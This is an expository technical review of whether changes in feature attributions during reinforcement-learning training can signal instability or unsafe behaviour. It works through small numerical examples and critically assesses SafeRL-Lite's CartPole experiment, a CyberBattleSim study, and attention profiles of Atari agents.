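# Attribution stability as a training-time diagnostic in reinforcement learning

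## Feature attribution and its stability over training

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each feature of the input (such as a pixel, a word, or a sensor reading) contributes to it. Researchers usually compute these scores once, on a finished model. Less often, they recompute the scores throughout training to see whether they settle or keep changing.

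Performance in reinforcement learning can collapse partway through training, so some researchers hope to use changes in feature attributions as a diagnostic. Attributions that fluctuate sharply might signal that learning has become unstable or that the trained system will break a safety limit. In *SafeRL-Lite*, Mishra, Phung and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of this idea after a small pole-balancing experiment, writing that trends in explanations "align closely with learning stability and constraint satisfaction".

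### Reinforcement learning and constraints

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. At each step it observes a state, which is a list of features, and picks an action. The environment then gives the agent a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of all rewards from some step onward, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that.

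Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, keeps an estimate of these values and corrects it after every step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and b stands for any action available there. The error δ is the gap between the old estimate and what the agent has just learned, and α sets how much of that gap the correction closes. The agent then prefers the action with the highest Q-value. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate Q-values.

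Take a warehouse cart that earns reward for covering ground. Its state has three features (clear distance ahead, speed and battery charge) and it can drive on or brake. To add a speed limit, an engineer can define a cost c that equals 1 on every step above the limit and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form of the resulting problem, which researchers call a constrained Markov decision process:

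$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right] \text{ while keeping } \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right] \le d$$

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards and c₀, c₁, c₂ the costs at successive steps. The symbol 𝔼 with subscript π is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows policy π. The agent should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost at or below the limit d.

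Because the constraint limits an expected value, it gives only statistical safety and does not prohibit individual violations, as the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out. For example, if the limit is an average of one violation per episode, ignoring discounting, a cart that has no violations in nine episodes and speeds for ten steps in the tenth still satisfies it. A stricter constraint must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as hard to learn, and engineers often enforce it from outside with a filter that overrides unsafe actions. A low violation count may then result from the filter and provide little information about the policy.

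### Attribution methods on a small Q-function

Suppose training has produced this estimate for one of the cart's actions:

Q(s, drive on) = 2 × distance − 1 × speed + 0.5 × charge + 1

In a state with distance 3, speed 4 and charge 6, the estimate is 6. How much of it comes from each feature depends on the attribution method.

Gradient saliency is the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to each feature. For a linear function, this is the size of each weight. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left saliency out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* because the absolute value hides whether a feature counts for or against the output. Gradient-times-input keeps the sign and multiplies the derivative by the feature's value. Ancona and colleagues call the derivative alone a local attribution because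 it describes the effect of a tiny change around the present input. Multiplying by the input gives a global attribution, which describes the feature's effect relative to a baseline, here zero.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a set F of n features, feature i receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

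where v(C) is the model's output when only the features in C are known. In words: let the features join one at a time, record how much the output moves when feature i joins, and average over every possible order of joining. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties make a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third. The scores always add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

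Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values. SHAP handles unknown features by averaging the model's output over their possible values. For a linear function with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i simplifies to its weight times (its value minus its average), because learning the feature changes the expected output by that amount regardless of which other features are already known. Suppose the cart's average state is distance 2, speed 5 and charge 6.

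| Feature | Value | Average | Weight | Gradient saliency | Gradient × input | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Speed | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Charge | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

The Shapley values sum to 3, the difference between the current estimate of 6 and the estimate of 3 for the average state. Speed has a negative score in one column and a positive score in the next because a speed of 4 lowers the estimate relative to standing still but raises it relative to the cart's usual speed of 5. Both scores are correct for their own baselines, so a study that tracks "the attributions" over training has already chosen a baseline.

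Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a neural network's output score among the input features. It works backwards layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it fed forward. The input features' shares add up to the output score, apart from what constant terms absorb. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists LRP as one of three families of saliency method, alongside gradients and perturbation (altering part of the input and measuring how the output changes). For the cart's function, the common ε version of LRP again gives 6, −4 and 3. Ancona and colleagues proved that this version gives the same result as gradient-times-input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

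Computing Shapley values also requires choosing how to fill in the unknown features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) examines two options for linear models. The first draws the missing values independently of the known ones, while the second draws them from values that usually occur with the known ones. If the cart tends to slow down near obstacles, the second option gives distance some credit for what it reveals about speed. It can even give a non-zero score to a feature that the model never uses. Beechey and colleagues show this with a function that takes two correlated inputs but depends on only one.

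### Action, value estimate and outcome

An image classifier has one obvious output to explain, whereas an agent has at least three candidates: the action it chooses, its estimate of the return, and the return it then collects. Beechey and colleagues call these behaviour, prediction and outcome, and use a simple case to show how much explanations of the three can differ.

A vehicle comes to a junction with a sign that reads "right, 10 miles". The left turn leads to the destination by a route of the same length. Assume that the vehicle can work out its turn from either the direction or the distance, and that it chooses at random if it has neither. For the action, the direction and the distance each get a Shapley value of +0.25, because together they raise the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. For the outcome, each gets 0, because the vehicle arrives equally soon either way. For the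 predicted return, each gets −0.25, because the sign shows that the vehicle is at the farther of its two junctions, where the return is 8 compared with an average of 8.5.

Their Tic-Tac-Toe example is more worrying for monitoring training. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the expected return is zero on every board and all nine squares get zero attribution for the value estimate. On the example board, the agent loses at once unless it blocks a line. The value attributions don't reflect this threat, but the outcome explanation rightly puts the most weight on the opponent's two marks.

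Many practical tools nonetheless attribute Q-values or state values, including the software of Mishra and colleagues. In an earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey and his co-authors concluded that Shapley values of a value function explain its predictions but not the agent's performance. A Q-learning agent does use Q-values to choose its action, but only the differences between actions affect the choice. If each unit of battery charge adds 0.5 to the value of both driving on and braking, charge contributes to both estimates without influencing the choice. If training halved both weights, the attributions would change but the cart would behave exactly as before. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work that covers both sides, in which researchers generated separate saliency maps for an agent's policy and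 value function.

### Attribution drift

Attribution drift is the change in attributions on the same inputs between two checkpoints, that is, two saved copies of the model from one training run. Attribution stability means that drift stays low over several successive checkpoints. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, supplies a workable formula, written for text classifiers but not tied to text. Take the absolute attributions for an input x, scale them to sum to 1, and call the result E_t(x) at checkpoint t. Then

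$$d_t(x) = 1 - \rho\left(E_t(x), E_{t-1}(x)\right), \qquad D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} d_t(x)$$

where ρ is a measure of similarity and P is the probe set, a fixed set of inputs on which attributions are recomputed at every checkpoint. Dhayalkar uses Spearman rank correlation for ρ and mentions cosine similarity as a substitute. He also derives from the curve a date at which attributions settle.

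Suppose the cart's weights change from 2, −1 and 0.5 to 1.5, −1.25 and 0.5 by the next checkpoint. In the same state, gradient-times-input goes from 6, −4, 3 to 4.5, −5, 3. Distance and speed have swapped ranks, so the Spearman correlation of the absolute scores is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5, and drift is 0.5. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists as vectors, is 56/(7.81 × 7.37) ≈ 0.97, so drift by that measure is only 0.03. The gap between the two drift values is partly an artefact of having only three features, because the Spearman correlation can then take just four values when there are no ties. On inputs with hundreds of words or pixels, the possible values are much closer together.

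Spearman drift can also be lower than cosine drift. If the weight on distance had tripled to 6 with the others unchanged, the ranks would be the same, so Spearman drift would be 0, while cosine drift would be 0.09. If the weight on speed had instead flipped from −1 to +1, both formulas would give exactly 0 because both use absolute values. Missing that change would be bad for a cart with a speed limit, because high speed would now raise the estimated value of driving on. Cosine drift computed on the signed scores would be 0.52.

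Low drift can also come from the attribution method itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a sanity check in which researchers randomize a network's layers one after another and recompute the saliency map each time. If the map hardly changes, it depends little on what the network has learned, so its stability during training would be uninformative.

Drift, in which the input stays fixed and the model changes, is different from two ideas with similar names. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, call an explanation stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the model stays fixed. The second idea is variation between training runs. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, trained 200 classifiers of French news texts that differed only in their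 random seeds, and kept 100 whose accuracies showed no statistically significant difference. LRP still gave these classifiers different explanations for the same text. This was supervised learning, but it suggests caution about treating settled attributions as correct, since an equally good run can settle on different ones.

Dhayalkar keeps the probe set fixed so that a change in attributions reflects a change in the model and not a different sample of inputs. This has little downside in supervised learning, where the training data stay the same, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, which change as its policy changes. If the probe set holds states from early training, when the cart never went faster than 5, it includes no states with a speed of 9, even though a later policy may spend most of its time at that speed. The gap would do no harm for the cart's linear function,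 which has the same gradient everywhere. A neural network's gradient varies across states, so drift on the old states could be near zero while the attributions that matter for present behaviour were changing fast. Engineers could add newly visited states and compare the two latest checkpoints on those, but the points on the resulting curve would no longer refer to the same inputs.

Shapley values also depend on the visited states through the averages. If the cart's policy changes so that its average state becomes distance 3, speed 4 and charge 6, the Shapley values in the table go from 2, 1 and 0 to all three being zero, even though the Q-function hasn't changed. Measuring changes in the model alone therefore requires freezing those averages along with the probe set.

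Approximating Shapley values adds further noise. Computing them exactly requires evaluating every subset of features, so Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an explainer network to predict them. They updated it alongside a DQN agent learning a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. When the explainer received one or two updates per policy update, its error spiked as the agent's return rose sharply. With ten or fifty updates, the error stayed relatively low. A drift curve computed with an explainer that lags behind the policy would therefore be least reliable during the large policy changes that monitoring is meant to detect.

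### Three claims

Studies that track attributions, or other signals, during training bear on three claims of very different strength.

The settling claim is that attribution drift falls during the same part of a run in which the return stabilizes. This is the easiest claim to support, but it is also easy to read too much into the evidence, because many quantities stabilize as training proceeds, including the size of the weight updates, and any two of them will correlate through that shared trend alone. Better evidence would be runs that stay unstable and keep a high drift, or drift that rises again when a stable run becomes unstable.

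The early-warning claim is that attributions start to change before performance collapses or violations rise. Testing it requires checking that order and measuring the lead time, which is the number of training steps between the warning and the failure. The test needs many runs, some that fail and some that do not, because the runs that do not fail are needed to measure how often the warning is a false alarm. All the checkpoints from a single run count as one case. The signal should also outperform those engineers already have, such as the return curve and the violation count.

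The safety claim is that stable attributions give reason to believe the agent is safe. This does not follow from the other two claims, as the cart example shows. Suppose that from the middle of training onward, the cart's Q-functions for both actions give speed a weight of zero and the other weights stay constant. Drift is then zero and the return is steady, but the cart may exceed its speed limit on most steps of every episode. To support the safety claim, stability would have to be combined with evidence about which features the agent uses and how that use affects violations. Attribution scores alone cannot supply the causal part of that evidence. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms and that a hypothesis based on them must be tested separately.

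## SafeRL-Lite: stable attributions and satisfied constraints on CartPole

SafeRL-Lite is an open-source Python library that adds constraints and explanations to DQN agents. Mishra and colleagues released it in June 2025 with a ten-page paper, and they base their conclusion about explanations, stability and constraints on the demonstration in that paper. The demonstration is direct evidence for the proposal because they measured feature attributions and constraint violations in the same reinforcement learning task.

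### The task and the wrapper

In CartPole, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent tries to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force at each step. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the task's documentation page in the Gymnasium software library, every step earns a reward of 1. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The four state features are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

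Mishra and colleagues added a speed limit of 0.5 for the cart in either direction and trained a DQN agent for 200 episodes. A wrapper, which is a layer of code between the agent and the environment, checks each action before it takes effect. It first computes the action's total excess:

$$E(s,a) = \sum_i \max\left(0, C_i(s,a)\right)$$

Here C_i is the amount by which action a in state s exceeds constraint i, and it is negative if the action stays within the limit. An action with a total excess of zero goes through unchanged. Otherwise the wrapper replaces it with the action that has the smallest total excess. Users can also set the wrapper to subtract a penalty λ from the reward for each broken constraint, or to end the episode. On CartPole, the wrapper enforced the limit at every step. The agent also received a penalty, but the paper doesn't give its size.

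It is unclear what that enforcement did. The excess over the speed limit is |v| − 0.5, where v is the cart's current velocity. This is the same for a left or right push, so it can't determine which to choose. To slow a fast cart, the wrapper would have to predict the velocity after a left push and after a right push, then compare the two. The software may do this, but the paper does not describe it.

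The library computes attributions using the gradient of the Q-values with respect to the state and KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by sampling subsets of features. Both methods explain the Q-value of a given action, so pole angle can score highly without affecting which push the agent prefers, like battery charge in the warehouse cart.

### What the run showed

The agent often broke the limit at first, but violations fell quickly, and Mishra and colleagues write that it was consistently choosing safe actions by episode 150. The mean SHAP values were 0.416 for pole angle, 0.312 for pole velocity, 0.192 for cart velocity and 0.065 for cart position. The SHAP values fluctuated early in training and later settled, with pole angle the highest. Gradients spiked during the early, unsafe phase and flattened as the agent improved.

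All of this fits the settling claim, but the paper supports it only by comparing plots by eye. It reports no measure of drift, correlation coefficient, or lead time, and it doesn't repeat the run with other seeds or compare attribution stability with another training signal such as the loss. A single run in which two curves level off is weak evidence that one tracks the other, since any two quantities that settle during training would look the same.

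More surprisingly, Mishra and colleagues list total reward per episode among their metrics but report no values and plot no curve. The "learning stability" half of their conclusion therefore has no direct measurement behind it. The violation count is also harder to interpret without the reward. The cart starts almost at rest, so an agent that drops the pole after a few steps has little time to break a speed limit. The fall in violations understates the improvement if episodes grew longer and overstates it if they stayed short. Reporting violations per step alongside total reward would have resolved this ambiguity.

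The attribution and constraint results are also hard to match in time. The SHAP heatmap covers 50 episodes, while training lasted 200. If those are the first 50, the heatmap stops 100 episodes before the agent had become consistently safe. The paper also describes the heatmap inconsistently. Pole angle becomes dominant over time according to the text, but it is consistently dominant according to the caption. Only the pattern described in the text would be an example of attributions that change and then settle.

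Another problem with the gradient spikes is that they depend on the scale of the Q-values. If training doubled every Q-value, every gradient would also double, but the agent's choices and the relative importance of the features would stay the same. Dhayalkar's drift formula avoids this by scaling the attributions to sum to 1 before comparing checkpoints. The CartPole heatmap shows raw gradients, so a spike could mean that the agent's reliance on particular features was changing, or only that its value estimates were briefly steep.

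### Which feature is which

The heatmap and the plot of SHAP values over time identify features by number. Mishra and colleagues call feature 0 the pole angle and feature 1 the pole's angular velocity. But Farama Foundation lists cart position first, cart velocity second and pole angle third. Gym's *Cart Pole*, the page for the older library whose environments SafeRL-Lite wraps, uses the same order.

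| Number | Feature in Gymnasium | Label in SafeRL-Lite's plots | Mean SHAP value of the Gymnasium feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cart position | Pole angle | 0.065 |
| 1 | Cart velocity | Pole angular velocity | 0.192 |
| 2 | Pole angle | – | 0.416 |
| 3 | Pole angular velocity | – | 0.312 |

The feature that dominates the heatmap is actually cart position, unless the library reorders the features, which the paper does not mention. But cart position has the smallest mean SHAP value of the four features, so the heatmap would contradict the averages. The plots over time would also no longer support the argument that pole angle came to dominate because balancing a pole depends on its angle. The second curve in those plots would be mislabeled and would actually show cart velocity, the constrained variable.

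SafeRL-Lite also describes its constraint inconsistently. The experimental set-up defines it as a limit on cart velocity, whereas the discussion of results gives "pole angle velocity thresholds" as the example of what the wrapper filters. These are different quantities, since a cart can roll at a steady high speed while the pole's angle stays constant. The constrained variable ranks third in mean SHAP value if it is cart velocity and second if it is the pole's angular velocity.

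### How much of the safety came from the wrapper

If the set-up is right and the limit applied to cart velocity, the agent's Q-values depended less on the constrained variable than on either feature of the pole. The agent may have learned to balance and relied on the wrapper to enforce the speed limit. That would be a serious problem for the safety claim, because the attributions would describe the agent while the wrapper kept the system within the limit.

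The ranking can't establish this, though, because the wrapper may have lowered the SHAP value of cart velocity without changing the Q-function. In the linear case, with an average velocity of zero and a weight of w, a cart moving at speed 2 would give velocity an attribution of size 2w. If a filter held the cart to a speed of 0.5, the attribution could never exceed 0.5w. A successful filter can therefore make the variable it controls look unimportant.

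The wrapper also makes the violation count harder to interpret, but a filter that works the same way in every episode cannot by itself explain why violations fell from the first episode to the last. The penalty discourages high speeds, so the agent may well have learned to avoid them. The decline could also come from reduced exploration. DQN agents usually take many random actions early on and fewer later, and random pushes will sometimes break a speed limit whatever the Q-values are. The paper gives no exploration schedule, so the size of this effect is unknown.

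The meaning of the violation count also depends on what the counter recorded. The stated metric is the number of steps per episode that violate the velocity limit, but the agent also logs unsafe actions and updates violation counters. If an agent proposed an unsafe push on a hundred steps and the filter replaced every one, counting proposals would give a hundred violations, while counting what the cart did could give none. The first count is better evidence about the policy itself, because the second also depends on the filter. Mishra and colleagues conclude that agents can learn safe policies "with zero violations" through the wrapper, but this conclusion doesn't distinguish between the two counts.

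The study shows only that the library can record attributions and violations during the same training process, and that both were less erratic later in training in the reported run. This is a reasonable demonstration of a tool, but it does not test whether either record predicts or explains the other.

### Measurements that would have tested the claim

CartPole takes little compute, so SafeRL-Lite could easily have run a proper test. It could have saved a checkpoint every five episodes, giving 40 per run, and recomputed attributions on a fixed probe set with speeds above and below 0.5. Attributing the difference between the Q-values of the two pushes would have tied the scores to the agent's choice. Alongside the drift, each checkpoint would also have needed a return and a violation rate, both measured without random exploration, and the number of times the filter intervened.

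The most informative change would be to vary the wrapper by training agents with the penalty alone, the filter alone, both, and neither. With an effective filter and no penalty, violations should be low from the first episode, while the Q-function is still changing fast. High drift in those early episodes would show that drift follows learning rather than constraint satisfaction. An agent trained with neither might learn to balance the pole reliably while exceeding the speed limit. Low drift in that agent would show that attributions can stabilize even when the policy keeps breaking the limit. The claim would have real support if drift stayed high whenever violations did, across all four versions.

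Twenty seeds for each version would make 80 runs. With 200 episodes of at most 500 steps, each run would take at most 100,000 steps, and the whole experiment at most 8 million. For comparison, OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, trained agents for 10 million steps and used five random seeds. OmniSafe also measures how much violations oscillate during training, partly by recording the largest one. Recording the largest violation would be useful on CartPole too, because a falling average can hide a late spike that a monitor should catch. Any warning threshold chosen on these runs would still need to be tested on new ones.

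### A similar claim for cyber agents

Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim in *Unveiling the Black Box*, about agents that simulate cyberattacks. In a version revised in January 2026, they argue that explanations drawn from training can reveal instability well before the reward does. Their signals are internal quantities rather than feature attributions, and include Q-values, the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and the temporal-difference (TD) error (δ in the Q-learning rule). The agents also have no safety constraint, so the evidence concerns only learning stability.

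The agents train in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator in which an attacker spreads through a computer network and earns more for more important machines (100 for a domain controller and 10 for a workstation, for instance). The clearest evidence comes from the largest network, with 500 nodes. There Goel and colleagues trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly and limits how far each update can move them. They tracked two signals:

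- Policy entropy, −Σ p log p over the action probabilities p, is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one is certain.
- The logit margin is the gap between the two highest action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. A margin of 3 makes the top action about 20 times as likely as the runner-up.

For the first 18 episodes, entropy was high and the margin was near zero, while the reward was volatile but improving. Between episodes 19 and 25, entropy fell almost to zero and the margin rose sharply. Goel and colleagues write that the reward was still improving at that point, but later collapsed and did not recover. The agent's behaviour narrowed as these signals changed. It favoured one action from about episode 18 to 27, then switched to connecting to a Git service and continued doing that until training ended at episode 50.

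This is better evidence of early warning than anything in the CartPole study because it gives an order of events, but it covers only one collapse. The account doesn't say in which episode the reward began to fall, so the lead time can't be calculated. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate. False alarms are a particular concern with entropy because agents that learn successfully also become more certain about what to do, and Goel and colleagues treat a growing preference for a few actions as a sign of maturing tactics. When comparing algorithms, they describe connecting to Git as a critical action that the PPO agent rightly came to favour on the 500-node network, but in their account of the collapse they treat the agent's commitment to that action as the failure. An engineer watching entropy fall at episode 20 would need a way to tell successful learning from collapse, and the study doesn't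 provide one.

Their second case at least has a comparison group. Q-learning agents usually learn from random samples of stored past experiences. Prioritised experience replay more often samples experiences with large TD errors, on the theory that agents learn more from surprises. On the networks of 100 and 500 nodes, agents with prioritised replay earned less than agents without it, and their TD errors stayed high for longer. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents kept relearning from unstable, short-lived experiences, and they rule out poor hyperparameter choices as the cause.

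The difference in TD error is a useful clue to what went wrong, but ruling out hyperparameters seems premature. The reported experiment used only one setting of prioritised replay, with the exponent that controls its strength at 0.6, and weaker prioritisation might have removed the problem. The TD errors also help explain the poor reward after the fact, but the study doesn't identify a point at which an engineer could have used the high errors to predict the lower final reward.

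## Attention profiles of Atari, Pong and arm-control agents over training

Goel and colleagues tracked Q-values, entropy and TD errors through training. Other researchers have tracked attributions, mostly in agents that learn video games from screen pixels. They usually use saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its attribution.

### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how far the agent's action scores moved:

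$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here I is the screen, I′ᵢⱼ is the same screen blurred around pixel (i, j), and π gives the action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. A second map covers the agent's estimate of its future reward. The agents trained for 40 million frames, and the comparison used copies saved 10 million frames apart.

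In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The Breakout maps had no clear focus early in training. Later, the action map centred on the ball and paddle, while the value map highlighted the upper left corner of the wall. Greydanus and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had learned the value of tunnelling through the bricks. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and fully trained ones picked out individual targets.

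Greydanus and colleagues judged all of this by eye. In Pong, the map of a strong agent about to return the ball highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and was not robust. They may be right, but this is a prediction about behaviour, and testing it requires changing the opponent.

Atrey and colleagues raised this objection against the whole field in 2020. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Atrey's team found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of interpretability claims. The 2026 study responds to the objection by pairing saliency measurements with tests of behaviour.

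Beylier and colleagues know of only two earlier studies that measured agents' saliency systematically. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used LRP to track how much a DQN agent attended to the objects in Breakout during training. They linked the emergence of strategies to the depth of the network and the size of its replay memory. Guo and colleagues (2021) compared the saliency maps of PPO agents with records of where human players looked. The agents' maps moved closer to human gaze during training, and this trend correlated with better performance. However, the two could be correlated only because both changed as training progressed.

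### From pixels to a share per object

Beylier and colleagues use "attention" for the share of a network's attribution that falls on one object. The word does not refer here to the attention layers of language models. They compute the shares in four steps:

1. They collect 50 screens on which every object of interest is visible and none overlap, and label the pixels that belong to each object.
2. For each screen, they run LRP from the network's output back to its last hidden layer, which has 512 units in the games. They keep the highest-scoring units that together account for at least 90% of the total.
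3. They run LRP from each of these units back to the pixels and add up the scores within each object.
4. They multiply each unit's object scores by the unit's own score, sum over the units, and average over the 50 screens.

In symbols, the attention to object o is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

where X is the set of screens, S the set of retained units, R_k(x) the score of unit k on screen x, and R_o^(k)(x) the part of unit k's activation that LRP traces to object o.

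Suppose three units have scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on a Breakout screen. The first two make up 90% of the total, so the third drops out. LRP traces the first unit's activation to the ball (0.7), the paddle (0.2) and the bricks (0.1), and the second unit's to the ball (0.25), the paddle (0.2) and the bricks (0.55). The ball then gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.45, the paddle 0.18 and the bricks 0.27, which are 50%, 20% and 30% of their sum.

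Such a profile is much easier to follow over training than thousands of pixels, but it discards information that a drift measure might need. Dhayalkar's formula computes drift on each input and then averages. The profile averages the attributions first, so opposite changes can cancel. If the brick share rose from 20% to 40% on half the screens and fell from 40% to 20% on the other half, the profile would stay the same. The LRP rule for the games also traces only positive contributions, so the profile cannot show whether an object raises or lowers the output. Absolute values hid the same information about the warehouse cart's speed.

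The standard profile also leaves out the background. When Beylier and colleagues included it in a check on their Pong agents, the gradient and perturbation methods put more than 60% of the attribution outside the labelled objects. They chose LRP as their main method partly because it put more attribution on the objects than any of the alternatives.

They used the same 50 screens throughout training. To check whether this fixed probe set distorted the results, they recomputed the Breakout profiles on newly generated screens. The overall course and the final shares agreed, but the ball and brick shares differed in size for DQN and QR-DQN at around 1 million and 4 million steps. The check supports the findings about where attention ends up, but gives less support for using the profiles in a monitor, which would have to react to changes in the middle of training.

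### Four algorithms on Breakout

The main experiment compared A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, with ten agents per algorithm and game. A2C and PPO adjust action probabilities directly, while DQN and QR-DQN estimate Q-values and learn from a replay buffer, which here held 100,000 past steps. QR-DQN predicts the spread of possible returns as well as their average. All four algorithms used the same network architecture up to the output layer.

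Early in training, the Breakout agents of every algorithm shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. The early shifts in the other three games were also similar across algorithms. This is the study's closest evidence for the early-warning claim, because it shows that attributions can change before the return does. But the shift came before an improvement, not a failure, and Beylier and colleagues do not report how many training steps earlier it came. A Breakout agent also scores very little until it can return the ball fairly reliably, so almost any internal change that learning requires, including changes in the weights, will come before the score rises.

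The algorithms diverged later. DQN and QR-DQN moved much of their attention back to the bricks, while A2C and PPO did not. To find out whether this affected play, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

An agent that averages 400 points normally and 20 with recoloured bricks has a Δr of −0.95. The test was repeated on every agent after each million training steps, with ten episodes per version of the game.

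| Algorithm | Final attention to bricks | Final score | Δr with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 |
| PPO | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | about 400 | close to −1 |
| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | close to −1 |

The clearest case is QR-DQN, whose final score matched those of A2C and PPO. An engineer watching only the return would have had no reason to suspect a difference, but the brick share indicated one. As a control, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the score display and of the wall above the bricks, altering a similar number of pixels. Neither change had a measurable effect on any algorithm, so the DQN and QR-DQN agents were not failing under every visual change.

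The test also shows whether a feature with a large attribution affects the agent's choices, which the SafeRL-Lite experiment left open. Recolouring the bricks ruined the agents' play, so the bricks' appearance must have affected what the agents did.

Attention varied with the algorithm, which weakens the case for attention as a predictor of fragility. Every agent with a high brick share estimated Q-values and learned from a replay buffer, and every agent with a low share did neither. The forty agents came from only four algorithms in two families. Some other property of Q-learning with replay could make an agent both attend to the bricks and fail when they change colour, without the attention causing the failure. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference in attention to the replay buffer, so varying its size might separate the explanations. If DQN agents with different buffer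 sizes had different brick shares, and those with the lowest shares coped best with new colours, the case would be much stronger. Buffer size could still affect fragility by another route, but the comparison would at least stay within one algorithm.

A high brick share by itself also does not mean that an agent will play badly on the normal game. Only DQN showed an early rise in attention to the bricks, and this coincided with its plateau at about 200 points. However, QR-DQN ended with a similar brick share and twice the score.

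### Testing whether the profiles differ

Beylier and colleagues used a test called analysis of similarities (ANOSIM) to check whether the final profiles differed between algorithms in all four games. For each game, it takes the distances between every pair of the 40 profiles, which makes 780 pairs, and ranks them from smallest to largest. The statistic is

$$R = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{between}} - \bar{r}_{\text{within}}}{M/2}$$

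where the two averages are the mean rank of pairs from different algorithms and the mean rank of pairs from the same algorithm, and M is the number of pairs. R is 1 if every pair from the same algorithm is closer together than every pair from different algorithms. It is about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference.

The values were 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pacman, which is strong separation. The p-value was 0.01 in every game. That may look borderline, but it is the lowest value the test could give. ANOSIM shuffles the algorithm labels many times and counts how often a shuffled R is at least as large as the real one. With m shuffles, of which b reach the real value, p = (b + 1)/(m + 1). Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles, so even when none of them reached the real value, p was 1/100. More shuffles would probably have given a much smaller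 number. For the same reason, the identical p-values can't show which game had the clearest separation. (The label "p < 0.01" beside the plots can't be right, because 99 shuffles cannot produce a value below 0.01.)

Beylier and colleagues call the profiles "stable signatures", meaning that agents trained separately with the same algorithm ended up with similar profiles. This is consistency between runs, not attribution stability. It need not conflict with the finding of Bogaert and colleagues that equally accurate text classifiers had different explanations for the same text. Those were explanations of single texts, whereas the profiles are sums over whole objects, averaged over 50 screens, which leaves far less room for separately trained networks to differ.

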